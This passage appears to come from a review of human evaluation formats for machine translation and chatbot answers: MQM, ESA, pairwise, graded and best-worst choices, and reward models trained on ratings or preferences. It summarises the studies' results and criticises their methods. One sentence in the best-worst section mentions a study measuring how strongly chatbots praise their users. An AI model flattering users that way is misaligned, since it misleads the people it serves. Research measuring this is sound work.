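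Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three professional translators judge each translation in three formats: MQM with one translation on the screen, MQM with two side by side, and a graded preference with five options, including "about the same". The experiment covered five pairs of Chinese-to-English systems and five pairs of English-to-German systems. The systems in each pair had similar scores on an automatic metric, which made this a hard test.

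| | MQM, one in view | MQM, two in view | Graded preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English (alpha) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German (alpha) | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Pairs of systems with a significant difference | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Agreement rose clearly in only one case, but showing two translations together helped more with consistency. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, raters treated it the same way 27% of the time when they saw one translation at a time and 68% of the time when they saw both together. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. But consistency also rose for translations that never appeared together, by about 20 points for Chinese to English and 18 for English to German. The raters had done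 the one-at-a-time task a year earlier, so their added experience could explain this general rise. If so, seeing the translations together added about 21 points for Chinese to English and 16 for English to German.

The three formats put nine of the ten pairs of systems in the same order, and the only reversal was not statistically significant. In Song and colleagues' significance tests, graded preferences separated more pairs of systems than either version of MQM, at about two thirds of the cost. This counts against their view that graded preferences miss subtle differences because they produce more ties. But nobody knows which systems were really better, so some of the extra differences could reflect a shared bias, such as a preference for longer translations.

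For single passages, graded preferences and one-at-a-time MQM gave the same verdict only about 55% of the time. The two versions of MQM, which differ only in how many translations the rater sees at once, agreed about 64% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore remains even when the task hardly changes. This supports the suspicion that much of the 58% disagreement Bansal and colleagues found came from noise and ties rather than a conflict between rating and choosing.

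Zouhar and colleagues extended ESA to as many as four translations at once. Professional translators scored ten English-to-Japanese translations of each document, nine made by machines and one by a person.

| Translations in view | Seconds per passage | Average gap between two raters' scores | Errors marked per passage | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 20.0 | 1.9 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 55 | 19.0 | 1.3 | 79.7 |
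| 3 | 54 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 76.9 |
| 4 | 59 | 19.0 | 1.6 | 76.8 |

They recommend showing three translations at once, which cut the time by 31% and brought raters closest together. But raters also marked about a fifth fewer errors than when they saw one translation at a time, and this accounts for most of the time saved. They may have stopped marking trivial errors or overlooked real ones. In a smaller experiment that showed no extra translations, clearer instructions, a tutorial and labelled steps of 5% reduced the gap between raters from 15.9 to 13.4, nearly as large an improvement as showing three translations.

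Scores also depended on how many translations raters saw at once. Averages were four to seven points higher with several translations than with one, although differences between raters may explain part of this, since each rater saw a given document in only one layout. The same two systems came top in every layout, and the same one came last. The human translation came fifth when raters saw it alone and third when they saw it with two or three others. A system's score also fell slightly but consistently when a stronger translation was on the same screen. A designer can therefore use this format to compare systems, as long as every screen shows the same number of translations and they are grouped at random.

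### Six methods for chatbot answers

*Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, by Popp, Keck and colleagues at the Fraunhofer research institute in Germany, compared a five-point rating, yes-or-no questions about quality, pairwise choices and best-worst choices. Participants judged eight answers to a question about a company web page, two from each of four language models. Five people used each scoring method. The researchers also collected spoken and written comments.

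GPT-4 came first and Mistral last with every method. Llama 2 came second with ratings, yes-or-no questions and best-worst choices, but Luminous, a German model, came second with pairwise choices. With only five people per method, this one swap could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 came first because its answers were consistent. Other models' best answers often beat both of GPT-4's, but their worst answers were much worse.

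All four methods also correlated with an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. Popp and colleagues present this correlation as evidence of validity, but they had used the same measure to select each model's worst answer, so half the material was chosen to score badly on it. Any method that detects bad answers would therefore correlate with the measure.

The differences in cost are larger.

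| Method | Minutes per person | People needed to compare the models | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 26 | 32 | €169 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 33 | 382 | €2,492 |
| Best-worst choice | 38 | 285 | €2,179 |
| Pairwise choice | 61 | 299 | €3,673 |

Most of the advantage of ratings comes from the estimated number of people, which depends on how clearly five people separated the models in each format. Five people are too few to estimate this well. The times are more reliable, but they depend on the design. In the pairwise version, people compared all 28 pairs on ten criteria, making 280 choices at about 13 seconds each. In the rating version, they gave 80 scores at about 20 seconds each. A single choice was faster than a single rating, as Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk would expect. Showing only well-chosen pairs would have removed much of the extra time and made the task less tedious.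 Three of the five people who compared pairs complained about its length, and some began to skim.

Best-worst choices took about 82 seconds for each set of four answers, although people judged only one broad criterion at a time. Researchers often prefer this format because earlier work found it more consistent than rating. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) gives this reason for using 718 best-worst choices to measure how strongly chatbots praise their users, and then converts the results to a scale from 1 to 7. The conversion needs care because best-worst choices are relative, so one compliment has to be the most intense even if the whole collection is mild.

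### Reward models trained on ratings or preferences

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected ratings and preferences for the same answers to train reward models on each type of data. They used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters as the base for every model and judged the models by their accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Method | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | Regression, which predicts the rating itself | 93.0% |
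| Preferences, without grades | Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Preferences, grades as margins | Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Preferences, grades as weights | Bradley-Terry | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then preferences with grades as weights | Regression, then Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |

Using the grades as weights means multiplying the usual loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Suppose that for pairs of a certain kind, 75% of the labels are "A is much better" and 25% are "B is slightly better". Without weights, the reward gap that minimizes the loss is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. With weights, it is ln(2.25/0.25), or 2.20. When all the labels have the same grade, a weight makes those pairs count for more in training but, unlike a margin, does not widen the gap.

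Ratings and preferences were nearly equal when each was used with its best method. The difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance, since an accuracy of 93% on a test of 2,985 pairs has a standard error of about half a point. Training on ratings first and then on preferences gave the best result, but its lead of 0.7 points is not conclusive either. Pushing the model further in the direction the second stage had changed it raised the score to 94.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether training uses everything raters recorded. Their results support this for the grades, since keeping only the winner seems to lower accuracy by about a point.

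The raters saw both answers whether they were giving ratings or preferences, so the experiment does not compare judging a single answer with comparing two. Early attempts to derive preferences from the ratings, instead of asking raters for them, produced weaker Bradley-Terry models. RewardBench tests only how a model ranks answers, and GPT-4 supplied some of its labels, so a high score partly reflects agreement with GPT-4. When Wang and colleagues trained chat models directly on the preferences with DPO, the models scored 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9% on Arena-Hard under the three ways of treating the grades, so the weights no longer gave an advantage.

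Raters did not agree closely on preferences at first, with a weighted kappa of 0.49. It rose to 0.84 after the researchers applied the same cleaning steps as for HelpSteer3-Preference, and to 0.88 when they also removed near-ties. The helpfulness ratings had reached 0.79. The higher figure for preferences may therefore be due more to removing difficult pairs than to the format.

The two kinds of reward model also differ in what their scores mean. A model trained on ratings predicts values between 0 and 4, and a 4 means "perfectly helpful" for any prompt if raters applied the scale evenly. Developers can use such a model to remove every answer it scores below 3. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores ran from about −33 to 3 and, as explained earlier, cannot be compared across prompts.

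#### Twelve thousand simulated set-ups

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) tested the theory described earlier in more than 12,000 training runs. They varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000 and the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. They judged the reward model by whether it could pick a good answer out of 500.

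One study compared Bradley-Terry with a simpler method, a classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward. This method loses some information, because a good answer counts as a loser if it was compared with a better one. Even so, the classifier did better overall, and Bradley-Terry was ahead only when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Human preference data usually contain more disagreement than that, so developers with uncleaned data have a reason to try the classifier.

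Sun and colleagues also found that comparing answers to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing answers to the same prompt. The benefit was largest when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality, as randomly drawn answers tended to be.

But these experiments used another reward model with added noise in place of human raters. It scored every answer on one common scale, and its errors depended only on the gap between two scores. The experiments on loudness and dot patterns cast doubt on whether people have such a common scale for both medical advice and poems. A designer should therefore test comparisons across prompts with human raters before relying on them.

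### Rating everything and comparing the ties

Ratings sort many items with relatively few judgments but leave ties. Pairwise comparisons separate close items but take many judgments, so designers can combine the two formats. *Strategy for Boosting Pair Comparison and Improving Quality Assessment Accuracy* (2020) uses existing ratings of images and video to make later pairwise comparisons more accurate.

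Mahmoudpour, Farias and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment*, divided the work between rating and comparison more strictly for light fields, which are images that let the viewer shift the viewpoint. Fifty people first rated 144 compressed or reconstructed versions of eight scenes as the same as the original, slightly worse, worse or much worse. In a second session, each person compared two versions only if they had rated both "slightly worse" or both "worse". Each person made about 188 comparisons, instead of the 1,236 needed to compare every pair within each scene.

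To combine the ratings with the direct comparisons, the researchers counted a higher rating as a win and equal ratings as half a win for each side. If someone had compared a tied pair directly, that person's choice replaced the tie. The researchers then fitted Thurstone's model to all the results. Adding the comparisons hardly changed the ranking, and the scores before and after correlated at 0.98. Scores from two laboratories correlated at 0.94.

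The test was how well the scores predicted the choices of a person whose data the model had not seen. The average log-likelihood per choice improved from −1.12 with ratings alone to −1.06 with the combined data, and it improved for all eight scenes. Both sets of scores still did worse than guessing 50% every time, which would score −0.69, because their predictions were far too confident. This is probably because people compared only the pairs they had found hard to tell apart, while the model assumed the same noise as for easier pairs. The combined scores may order close items better, but the distances between them are too large. A separate noise level for tied pairs might correct this.

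The result also does not show that comparisons were the best use of the second session, because Mahmoudpour and colleagues compared two sessions of work with the ratings from one. A fairer test would give another group a second session of ratings.

The design could still suit chatbot answers. Suppose a rater sorts 16 answers to one prompt evenly into four categories. Comparing every pair within each category takes 24 choices, which makes 40 judgments with the 16 ratings, instead of the 120 needed to compare all pairs. These comparisons should include the top category, which the light-field study left out, because most answers from strong models end up there. Raters should also compare a few answers that received different ratings. If they often choose the lower-rated one, the two formats are probably measuring different qualities, and merging the data would hide this.

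### The formats against the five tests

The table applies the five tests from the beginning to each format. "No direct test" means none of the experiments described so far measured that property for that format. The agreement figures use different statistics and materials, so they cannot be ranked.

| Format | Order of outputs | Size of differences | Comparison across prompts | Agreement | Cost |
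|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating on a few points | Misses a preference in nearly half of tied pairs | No direct test | Labels have a fixed meaning, but raters and batches shift the scores | Kappa 0.79 after cleaning | About 20 seconds each |
| Score from 0 to 100 | Damaged text scored lower in 86% of cases, after marking errors | No direct test | Averages shift with the number of outputs in view | Correlation 0.48 between groups, after marking errors | 34 seconds, with error marking |
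| Pairwise choice | Same first and last model as ratings | Measured only in units of rater noise | Simulated raters only | 63%, with half credit for ties | About 13 seconds each, but more judgments |
| Graded preference | Matches error marking for nine of ten pairs of systems | Weights raise reward model accuracy by about a point; size itself has no direct test | No direct test | Kappa 0.49 before cleaning, 0.88 after | About a third less than full error marking |
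| Best-worst choice | Same first and last model as ratings | No direct test | No direct test | No direct test | About 82 seconds per set of four |
| Magnitude estimation | Nearly the same order as ratings, for crimes | No direct test | Needs references of equal quality | 0.68, against 0.41 for ratings of overall quality | No direct test |
| Willingness to pay | Same as pairwise choice | No direct test with real money | Picks the model a rater prefers overall in 90% of cases | 67% on which answer is better | 6% to 10% more time than a choice |
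| Ratings, then comparison of ties | Predicts new choices better than ratings alone | Gaps between tied items too large | No direct test | Correlation 0.94 between laboratories | A second session of about 25 minutes |
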